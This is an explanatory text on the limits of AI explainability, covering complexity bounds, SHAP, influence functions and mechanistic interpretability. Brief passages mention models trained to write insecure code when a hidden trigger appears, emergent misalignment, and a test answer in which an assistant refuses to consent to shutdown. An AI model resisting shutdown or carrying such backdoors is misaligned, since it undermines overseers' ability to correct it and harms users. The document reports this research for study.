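A proof covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. An explanation could reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, such as a skin-lesion network's reliance on surgical ink, but only if a person can understand the explanation.

A page of text holds about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits per character, so in any language a page can describe at most 2 to the power of 24,000 different functions. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 functions that give each input one of two labels. Almost none of them can be completely explained in one page. A list of all the labels fills 44 pages, and most functions have no complete description that is much shorter. With 40 features, the list would fill about 46 million pages.

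This count shows that short explanations are rare among all possible functions. But training doesn't pick a function at random, so we can't infer from it whether the learned function has a short explanation. Some functions do. Any conjunction over 20 features, for example, can be described in 32 bits.

A neural network's code and weights are a complete explanation of the function it has learned, but they are far too long for a person to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026) estimate in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has 56 billion bits at eight bits per weight, so reading it would take 14 years. Memorising it would be even less feasible, since the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

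### The shortest complete explanation

There may be a shorter way to describe what a network computes than listing its weights. Kolmogorov complexity, which Goldblum and colleagues used for data, also applies to functions. The complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation of a function f as a second, simpler function g. Rao proves that if K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g, is less than K(f) by more than a constant, then g(x) differs from f(x) for at least one input x. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

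The theorem guarantees disagreement on only one input. Suppose we pick 1,000 inputs at random and reverse the label that a conjunction over 20 features gives each of them. Listing these exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, and for almost every choice of inputs, no much shorter program can list them. The original conjunction is over 300 times shorter than the list, yet it agrees with the altered function on 99.9% of inputs, which makes it an excellent explanation for many purposes.

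However, the behavior that matters may be in the remaining 0.1%. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. An explanation that left out the trigger would be right about nearly every request but would miss the insecure code.

Rao argues that regulators face a trilemma because they cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. The proof uses worst-case error, the largest disagreement between the explanation and the AI system on any input. With yes-or-no labels, this error is at its maximum whether the explanation is wrong about one input or half a million. The trilemma therefore holds if "negligible" means no errors at all, but it does not rule out an explanation with a very small average error.

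Rao also argues that for smooth functions, the length of any reasonably accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. This can't be true of every smooth function, because a score that adds up 20 features is smooth and a one-line formula describes it exactly.

### Accuracy, complexity and length

Suzuki and Wang connect the length of an explanation with how well the model performs. They consider models that assign probabilities to outputs, as language models do. Let Q(y|x) be the probability a model gives to output y for input x. A completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on x is a text e from which a fixed program can calculate Q(y|x) for every y, as precisely as anyone wants. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. With |e| as the length of the explanation in bits, they prove that

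−log₂ Q(y|x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model. The first term is the *log-perplexity*, the model's loss on the whole output, which is low for a good model. The inequality also holds on average over any distribution of inputs and outputs.

This holds because the explanation can be used to compress the output. Anyone who has x and e can calculate the model's probabilities and design a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for y then takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. Together, the explanation and the codeword form a program that produces y from x, so their total length cannot be much less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

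The table applies this to perfect models for three simple tasks, each with an output of 1,000 bits.

| Task | C(y\|x) | Log-perplexity | Shortest faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | Close to 0 | 0 | Short |
| Toss 1,000 fair coins | About 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Short |
| Return a fixed password with no pattern | About 1,000 bits | 0 | Nearly 1,000 bits |

The coin tosses are complex, but no model can predict them, so "every sequence is equally likely" is a complete explanation. The password needs a long explanation because the model has to get it right and it has no shorter description. Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot occur together: a complex environment, good performance, complete faithfulness and an explanation that people can understand.

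The strength of this limit depends on the length of the output. A program can always print y word for word, so C(y|x) exceeds the length of y by at most a constant. For a single input, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output. It requires almost nothing when the output is only "edible" or "poisonous". For an answer that fills a page, it may require up to a page of explanation, which people can read. The limit is severe only for very long outputs, such as images with millions of bits. An explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as one for any single input, but this minimum is again no more than about the length of the longest output.

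Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic environment. They hypothesize that ordinary language is complex enough for their conclusion to apply, and support this by pointing out that programs wrote text poorly until large language models arrived.

They use length because "understandable" is hard to define, and they argue that a very long explanation cannot be understood whatever it contains. A short program can replace an explanation that is long but regular, like "01" repeated a million times. Still, length is an imperfect proxy for understandability. Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program is only a few lines long, but nobody knows whether it will ever open the safe. A field guide to mushrooms has hundreds of pages, but a picker can look up one species without reading the rest.

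Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators assume no explanation will be completely faithful. They add that complete faithfulness may be possible where people can accept a simpler, less accurate model.

### Explaining one output

Most explanation methods in use are already partial. They are *post-hoc*, meaning they start from a finished model, and they usually explain a single output. Some calculate the *gradient*, which is how fast the model's score changes with each feature. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple rule to the outputs. Other methods find a *counterfactual*, which is a similar input that gets a different label, or an *anchor*, which is a rule such as "if it smells foul, the label is nearly always poisonous".

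*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and several based on gradients, all approximate the model near the input with a simpler function. They differ only in the neighborhood they use around the input and how they measure error. Two methods can therefore give different explanations of the same output without either being wrong.

SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, takes the difference between a model's score for an input and its average score, and divides it among the features. It fixes the features one at a time at their values in the input, drawing the rest at random from the data. A feature's share is the change in the expected score when that feature is fixed, averaged over all possible orders of fixing the features.

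Suppose half of all mushrooms smell foul, half have a ring, and the two features are independent. A score above zero means "poisonous". Here are two models:

| Foul smell | Ring | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0 | −1 |

Both models have an average score of 0.25 and give a score of 1 to a mushroom with both features, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.75 between the two features. In model A, fixing the smell first raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5, and fixing it second raises the score from 0.5 to 1, so the average increase is 0.375. In model B, the increases are 0.5 and 0.25, which also average 0.375. The ring gets 0.375 in both models too.

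The explanations are identical, but the models disagree about every mushroom with only one of the two features. Someone who reads that smell and ring contributed equally cannot tell whether the smell alone would have led to the same prediction.

In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. It covers methods such as SHAP, in which the feature values add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, and the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. For sufficiently rich classes of models, using such values to infer how the score would respond to changing a feature can be no better than guessing. Bilodeau's group suggests querying the model directly. In the example, a single query about a foul-smelling mushroom without a ring would distinguish A from B.

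### When an explanation rules out other functions

Which models can share an explanation depends on which models are considered possible to begin with. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by starting with F, the set of functions that someone considers possible before seeing an explanation. Learning the output at an input x₀ leaves F_predict, the functions in F that give this output. Learning the explanation as well leaves F_explain, the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation is valid.

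The explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict. Günther and colleagues measure this by *Rademacher complexity*, which, like the VC dimension, captures how well a set of functions can fit arbitrary labels. One draws n inputs at random and labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The complexity is

Rₙ(F) = E[ highest value over f in F of (1/n) · (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ]

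where σ₁ to σₙ are the random labels. For functions with values between −1 and 1, it is 1 if the set can fit every labelling perfectly and 0 if the set contains a single function.

This definition excludes some explanations that are faithful but useless. For example, "The model predicted poisonous because its output was poisonous" is accurate, but it leaves F_explain the same as F_predict. At the other extreme, if the model is known to be linear, its output and gradient at one point determine the whole function, so F_explain has only one member and its complexity drops to zero.

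The gradient is much less useful when F contains every differentiable function. Suppose a model's score depends on cap width w, is 0.5 at 40 millimetres and has a slope there of 0.1 per millimetre. If the score follows a straight line, it will be 0.9 at 44 millimetres. But the function

0.5 + 0.001 · sin(100(w − 40))

has the same score and slope at 40 millimetres and never leaves the range from 0.499 to 0.501.

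The general proof uses the same trick. It starts with any n inputs with random labels and a function that fits them as well as possible. The inputs almost certainly don't include x₀, so one can bend the function in a tiny region around x₀ to give it the required gradient at x₀ without changing its value at any of the n inputs. The functions that match the explanation can therefore fit random labels as well as those that match only the output.

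One has to limit how fast the function's slope can change, as well as how steep the function can be. A limit on steepness alone does not help, since the slope of the ripple above never exceeds 0.1. If the slope changes by at most 0.01 per millimetre, the score at 44 millimetres must lie between 0.82 and 0.98. The ripple exceeds this 0.01 limit, because its slope changes at a rate of up to 10 per millimetre. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative whenever both limits hold.

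The explanation can also include the missing limit. A gradient is informative for functions of limited steepness if it comes with a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of x₀. A verifier could sometimes supply this guarantee for a network of ReLU units. The network is exactly linear in any region where no unit's input changes sign, so the gradient and the output at one point describe it completely there.

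SHAP uses the model's behaviour over a much wider range of inputs, but it has a similar weakness. Günther and colleagues study decision trees, which classify an input by a series of questions about its features. SHAP values are uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep. Apart from the average score, these values depend only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. Random inputs almost never do when the features are continuous measurements, so a deep tree can fit any labels on them and still produce the required SHAP values. A tree with at most three questions on each path has at most eight final regions, which leaves less freedom to adjust its scores. For trees of limited depth, SHAP becomes informative once there are enough random inputs.

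The paper's original title stated that informative explanations exist only for simple functions. The new title asks when explanations are informative, which suits the results better. A function can be nearly linear overall and still have ripples that make its gradient meaningless. A stability guarantee can make the gradient informative even when the function has no global limit on how fast its slope changes.

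The definition is also stricter than many users need. According to Günther and colleagues, an anchor that holds without exception can be informative, but one that holds for 99% of the inputs it covers is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because the exceptions could fall on any given inputs. Yet if a new mushroom is drawn at random from those the anchor covers, a user can still be 99% confident of the model's label. The definition doesn't count this as information because it allows the function to be chosen after the inputs.

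Its main lesson is that a local explanation supports conclusions about other inputs only when combined with an assumption about the function. Training examples have the same limitation. For large networks, nobody has written down a suitable set F, so users who generalise from a gradient usually rely on an unstated assumption.

### The cost of finding a reason

An explanation may be short and true but hard to find. A *sufficient reason* for an output is a set of features whose values determine the label regardless of the values of the other features. If a model always outputs "poisonous" when the smell is foul, the smell alone is a sufficient reason. For a model with 20 yes-or-no features, checking this by brute force takes 524,288 queries, one for each combination of the other 19. This is a verification problem like those in the neural network competition, because the label must stay the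 same throughout a region.

In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer such questions for linear rules, networks of ReLU units and a kind of decision diagram that includes decision trees. "Fast" in the table means in polynomial time.

| Question | Linear rule | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features to change to get another label? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
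| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Fast | NP-complete | Probably harder still |
| If only some features are known, how many inputs get a given label? | Hard | Fast | Hard |

No question is easier to answer about the network than about the decision tree or the linear rule, which supports the common view that networks are harder to interpret. But decision trees and linear rules are the usual examples of models that people can read, and at least one question about each is hard to answer. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends partly on what someone wants to know about it.

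As with verification, these are worst-case results, so a program may still find a short reason quickly for a particular network. The task is also easier if the reason may have rare exceptions, since efficient algorithms then exist with guarantees about both its length and how often it holds.

### Explanations from an interested party

We have assumed so far that the person explaining a model wants to explain it accurately, but a lender who refuses a loan may prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue on legal, philosophical and technical grounds against using post-hoc methods to meet legal duties to explain in such situations.

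When features are correlated, the lender has some choice over which ones appear in the explanation. In the first of the two woods described earlier, every poisonous mushroom smells foul and has a ring, and no edible one has either trait. Suppose half the mushrooms are poisonous, and a model gives 1 to those that smell foul and 0 to the rest. SHAP then assigns 0.5 to the smell and nothing to the ring. The usual way of calculating SHAP values combines features from different mushrooms, so it also uses the model's scores for foul-smelling mushrooms without a ring and for ringed ones without the smell. Neither kind exists in this wood. By swapping these two scores, the model's owner can move the whole 0.5 from the smell to the ring without changing any decision about a real mushroom. Günther and colleagues construct a similar example. In the same way, a lender whose data always pair certain postcodes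 with low incomes could make income the only one of the two in the explanation.

An outsider could try to catch such a lender by comparing many explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor, or a group of users, who collect a model's decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, which can be very large when there are many features. A local explanation applies only to a small region around an input, so the auditor needs other inputs from that region to check it. If the region contains one in a million inputs, an auditor who draws inputs at random must draw a million on average to find one from the region.

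Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. The explanation must clearly and meaningfully describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to give a complete account of the learned function.

### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of explaining ones they can't. She pointed out that an explanation that agreed with the model on every input could replace the model. If the explanation disagrees with the model on some inputs, people cannot rely on it in a particular case. A readable model does not need a separate explanation that might disagree with it.

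Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues found a rule that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can see that this rule treats young men differently and argue about whether it should.

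Reading a model can also reveal a dangerous pattern in the data. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. The models had learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Using this pattern would have improved a model's accuracy on test data from the same hospitals, but a doctor who read the model could recognise that sending asthma patients home because of it would kill some of them.

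Caruana's readable models were *generalised additive models*, which score each feature separately, and sometimes a few pairs of features, then add up the scores. Each part can be drawn as a graph. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of these models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Rudin gives a reason to expect this in many problems: a large Rashomon set may well include a simple model.

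In 2025, however, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on datasets with up to 10,000 rows. If this advantage holds up in use, choosing a readable model for such data will mean less accurate predictions. Even when a readable model exists, finding it can be computationally hard, as with rules made of three conjunctions.

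A readable model does not guarantee better decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates than people who saw only its output. However, they followed its good estimates no more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the additional information overwhelmed them.

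Rudin's argument is strongest for tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age or number of earlier offences. A single pixel means nothing, so a short rule about pixels would explain little. Her group has built image networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, and these were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. A user can see which examples the network matched, but a neural network that nobody can interpret still computes how alike two patches are.

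## Explanations from the training data and from inside the network

Methods such as SHAP describe how a trained model's output depends on its input. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a mushroom may instead want to know which training examples led to it, or what the network computed to produce it. Researchers can test answers to these questions by retraining the model without certain examples, or by altering parts of the network and observing the output.

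### The effect of one training example

An *influence function* estimates how a model would have changed if one training example had been left out or given more weight. Frank Hampel developed the idea for statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has weights θ, and let θ* be the weights that minimise the average loss on N examples. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε and the loss is minimised again, the best weights move by approximately

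−ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) lists how fast the loss on z rises as each weight increases. H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights move further in directions where the average loss rises slowly. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in any quantity f, such as the loss on a new input, is

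(1/N) · ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Suppose a model has a single weight, its guess at the cap width of the next mushroom, and the loss is half the squared error. The guess that minimises the loss is the average of the training examples. If 100 caps average 50 millimetres and one of them measures 149, the gradient for that cap is 50 − 149 = −99, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the cap will lower the guess by 0.99 millimetres, and the true decrease is exactly 1 millimetre.

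Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this formula. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights can fit about equally well, in which case H may have no inverse. H is also enormous, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to models up to that size. They replaced H with a related matrix and added a small constant to its diagonal, which guarantees that it has an inverse. They made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices.

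One test case was an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training texts only shared phrases with the answer. One was a news report about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a crew says goodbye to the ship's computer, Hal. In general, influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that the models did not copy typical answers from a handful of them.

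Word order had a surprisingly large effect. A training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. This implied that a model might learn a fact in one order but fail when asked about it in the reverse order. Lukas Berglund and colleagues soon reported such failures in language models, so the analysis of training data had pointed to a weakness that also appeared on other inputs.

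Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the effect of adjusting a trained model to give one example more weight, with a penalty for changing the model's parameters or its other outputs. They did not check the estimates by retraining, which would have taken too much compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise treats influence in neural networks as a measure of how a trained model responds to extra weight on an example, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

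### Predicted influence and actual retraining

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested four methods against retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, then retrained it 400 times on altered versions of the data. For each of 50 test texts, they compared the order each method predicted for the retrained models' losses with the actual order.

| Method | Information it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
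|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few stages of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how each training example's weight affected the final result. In their own tests, it predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data with a correlation of 0.96 for an image network and 0.97 for a language model with two billion weights. The predictions were worse when they removed 20%, because the formula is a straight-line approximation. The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and must be repeated for each output to be explained. It also requires records of the training run, so an outsider who has only the finished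 model's weights cannot use it.

These high correlations apply to a single run, with the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. Other seeds can give different models, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the whole range of results changes with the data. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test that averages over this randomness. It removed 50 training texts one at a time and repeated the experiment with 50 seeds, which took 2,550 training runs in total. Two fast methods that use only the finished models predicted the average effects with correlations of 0.36 and 0.40. These are clearly better than chance, but too weak to establish that a particular text caused an output.

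MAGIC can also fail on longer runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Some arithmetic examples multiplied a number and then added to it, and the test problems reversed this order. Over a full run of about 30,000 steps, MAGIC's calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their size prevented this, but the predictions then had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99.

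Even the accurate rankings did not carry over to a run with another seed, and the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.09. Patterns for whole kinds of data were similar in both runs. Examples with worked steps were especially likely to have large effects, helpful or harmful. When Lee and colleagues removed all of these examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. This may be partly because the worked examples had the same format as the test.

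Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested in *Under the Influence* whether the texts that influence functions score highly are the ones that contain the relevant information. They removed every sentence they could find that used a certain grammatical construction, or that contained both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and trained a second model on the rest. For the questions that only the model trained on the full data answered correctly, they checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences.

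The results depended heavily on the subject. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring texts contained the same construction. For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", the best figure for the largest model was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the texts that didn't match were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for reflexive pronouns.

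Some facts may have no decisive training example. Of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported, the model trained on Wikipedia got about 660 right. The second model, trained without the sentences that mentioned both parts of these facts, still got about 400 of them right. It may have used sentences that mentioned only one part, or sentences that the filter missed.

Influence scores can be useful even when they do not identify a single cause. Quirke and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Louis Jaburi and others traced emergent misalignment, the effect that Betley's group discovered, to particular training data. Removing the highest-scoring data reduced the misalignment at least as much as removing the data that a leading classifier for harmful text had flagged. But someone had to observe the bad answers first, because the scores predict how changing the training set would affect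 a known output. On their own, they cannot be used to identify which new inputs will produce a bad one.

### A network that adds on a circle

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a trained network carries out. A *circuit* is a group of the network's units, together with the connections between them, that carries out a particular task.

The best-known example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which counting starts again from zero at 113, like the hours on a clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that the network turns this addition into rotation around a circle.

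1. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle of a × 360°/113. The number 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combines the two points using the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the matching one for the sine. This gives the point at 477.9°, which is the same as 117.9°.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between this point and the point for c. The score is highest for 37, which is also at 117.9°.

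One circle is not enough in practice, because 38 is only 3.2° from 37 and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses several circles, each with steps of a different multiple of 360°/113. On a circle with steps 40 times as large, 38 is 127° from 37 and scores −0.61. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0.39 for 38. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks in the original study used between three and eight circles.

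Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activity. They tested the explanation by removing individual frequencies from the computation and observing how the answers changed. The explanation is nearly complete, because anyone can use it to work out the answers to all 12,769 possible questions, including those not in the training data. But the network carries out the algorithm only approximately, and with so few possible questions, it is simpler to check its answers by running it on all of them.

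The explanation also helped clarify how the network learned. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as *grokking*. The rotation algorithm had been forming gradually before the test error suddenly fell. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicated the main result, notes that the responsible parts of the network appeared before the sharp change in test loss. Measuring those parts could therefore help predict the change, but Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already analysed a fully trained network.

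A similar network may need a different explanation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* cites work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task, and proposes a more abstract description to cover them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simpler two-layer network and attributes the frequencies it learns to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that start with favourable random weights win out, so the circuit would depend partly on the random seed.

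### Tracing an answer through a production model

Modular addition has an exact mathematical definition, so the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. A commercial language model performs many tasks, and a single unit often takes part in several unrelated ones. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced a method for such models in *Circuit Tracing*.

They first train a *replacement model*, in which new components imitate some of the original network's layers. The new components represent the activity as a combination of *features*, patterns that people can often label, such as "Texas" or "name a capital city". For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, and show the results in an *attribution graph*. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a PyPI package for making such graphs, the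 graphs also contain "error nodes", which stand for activity in the original model that the features fail to reproduce. Whatever passes through these nodes remains unexplained.

A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, which suggests that the model worked out the state first. To test this, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". A keyword shared between question and answer could not explain that result. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* highlights the paper's finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

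The successes are selected examples. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website that summarises research papers, the graphs provided satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. This is a rough judgement about prompts that the researchers chose to try, so it does not mean that anyone can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. The graphs are also harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output, according to the same summary.

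The original graphs also didn't explain *attention*, the part of the computation that determines which earlier words a transformer takes information from. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention in terms of features. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have collaborated on replications and extensions. In 2026 Jianhui Chen and two colleagues connected this work with influence functions by tracing interpretable units inside language models back to the training data.

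Researchers can use an attribution graph to predict how altering a feature will change the answer to the graph's prompt, as the swap from Texas to California showed. The graph is much less useful for predicting what happens on other prompts. The model might identify the state as an intermediate step for Dallas but retrieve the answer directly for a more famous city, and researchers would need another graph to find out. The rotation algorithm covers every possible question, but researchers have no comparable explanation for Haiku.

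### Several circuits that pass the same tests

More than one explanation can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", the rule in the earlier example where mushrooms are poisonous if they have a ring or spots but not both.

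Two different algorithms give the right label for all four kinds of mushroom:

- Check whether the mushroom has at least one of the two features, and whether it has both. It is poisonous if the first answer is yes and the second is no.
- Check whether it has a ring without spots, and whether it has spots without a ring. It is poisonous if either answer is yes.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two common ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that could produce all the right outputs on their own, and then tried to interpret the units in each one. Many circuits made no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In the second, they started with candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their intermediate steps. To test a match, they set the activity there to its value for another input and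 checked whether the output changed as the algorithm required. More than one algorithm passed perfectly, and the same algorithm could pass in several places.

These explanations conflict because they attribute different intermediate steps to the same network, or place the same steps in different units. This resembles underspecification, except that the candidates are explanations rather than hypotheses, and they do equally well on intervention tests rather than on a test set.

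Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Researchers could stop demanding a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or allow people to change it. They could adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Philosophers of science also accept that one phenomenon can have several explanations, but usually because these serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues kept both the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed.

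Accepting more than one explanation is reasonable for someone who only needs the right label, since both algorithms give every mushroom the same label. It is riskier for someone who wants to claim that a model reached an answer in a particular way, as in the Dallas example. The experiment does not show how many rival explanations that example has. A task with four possible inputs provides very little evidence for choosing between explanations. A language model has far more possible inputs, but it also has vastly more possible circuits, too many for anyone to list.

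### From an explanation to a proof of accuracy

One demanding test of an explanation is to use it in a proof about the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest of several numbers.

Suppose a network takes four numbers from 0 to 63 as input. Running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs gives its exact accuracy. This proves the accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but the length of the proof grows exponentially with how many numbers the input contains.

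A shorter proof can use the explanation that the network attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output. One can then check the two steps separately, the first on 2,016 pairs of different numbers, where the larger should receive more attention, and the second on 4,096 combinations of an attended number and a possible output. The proof combines the worst results of these checks. If the worst case still gives the right answer for a group of inputs, the proof counts the whole group as correct without running the network on any of them. If not, it has to count the whole group as wrong, even though the network may get most of it right.

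A shorter proof therefore tends to guarantee a lower accuracy than the network achieves. Gross and colleagues tried proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible. An explanation that matches the network more closely also gives a tighter guarantee, so the tightness can be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to apply this to any explanation of a network's mechanism. A program takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still valid but is likely to be weak.

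This grading can expose gaps that other tests miss. Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied it to networks that had learned operations related to modular addition. They could not obtain useful guarantees from earlier explanations of such networks and needed a more detailed explanation of their own.

The main obstacle for larger models is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a short proof could use. Suppose 100 such differences each shift a score up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.1. A proof without information about the directions has to allow for a total of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. The problem gets worse as errors pass from one part of a network to the next. Even in these one-layer networks, the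 researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates could treat the 100 differences as random and allow for a total near 0.1, but they would no longer rule out an input on which the differences all point the same way.
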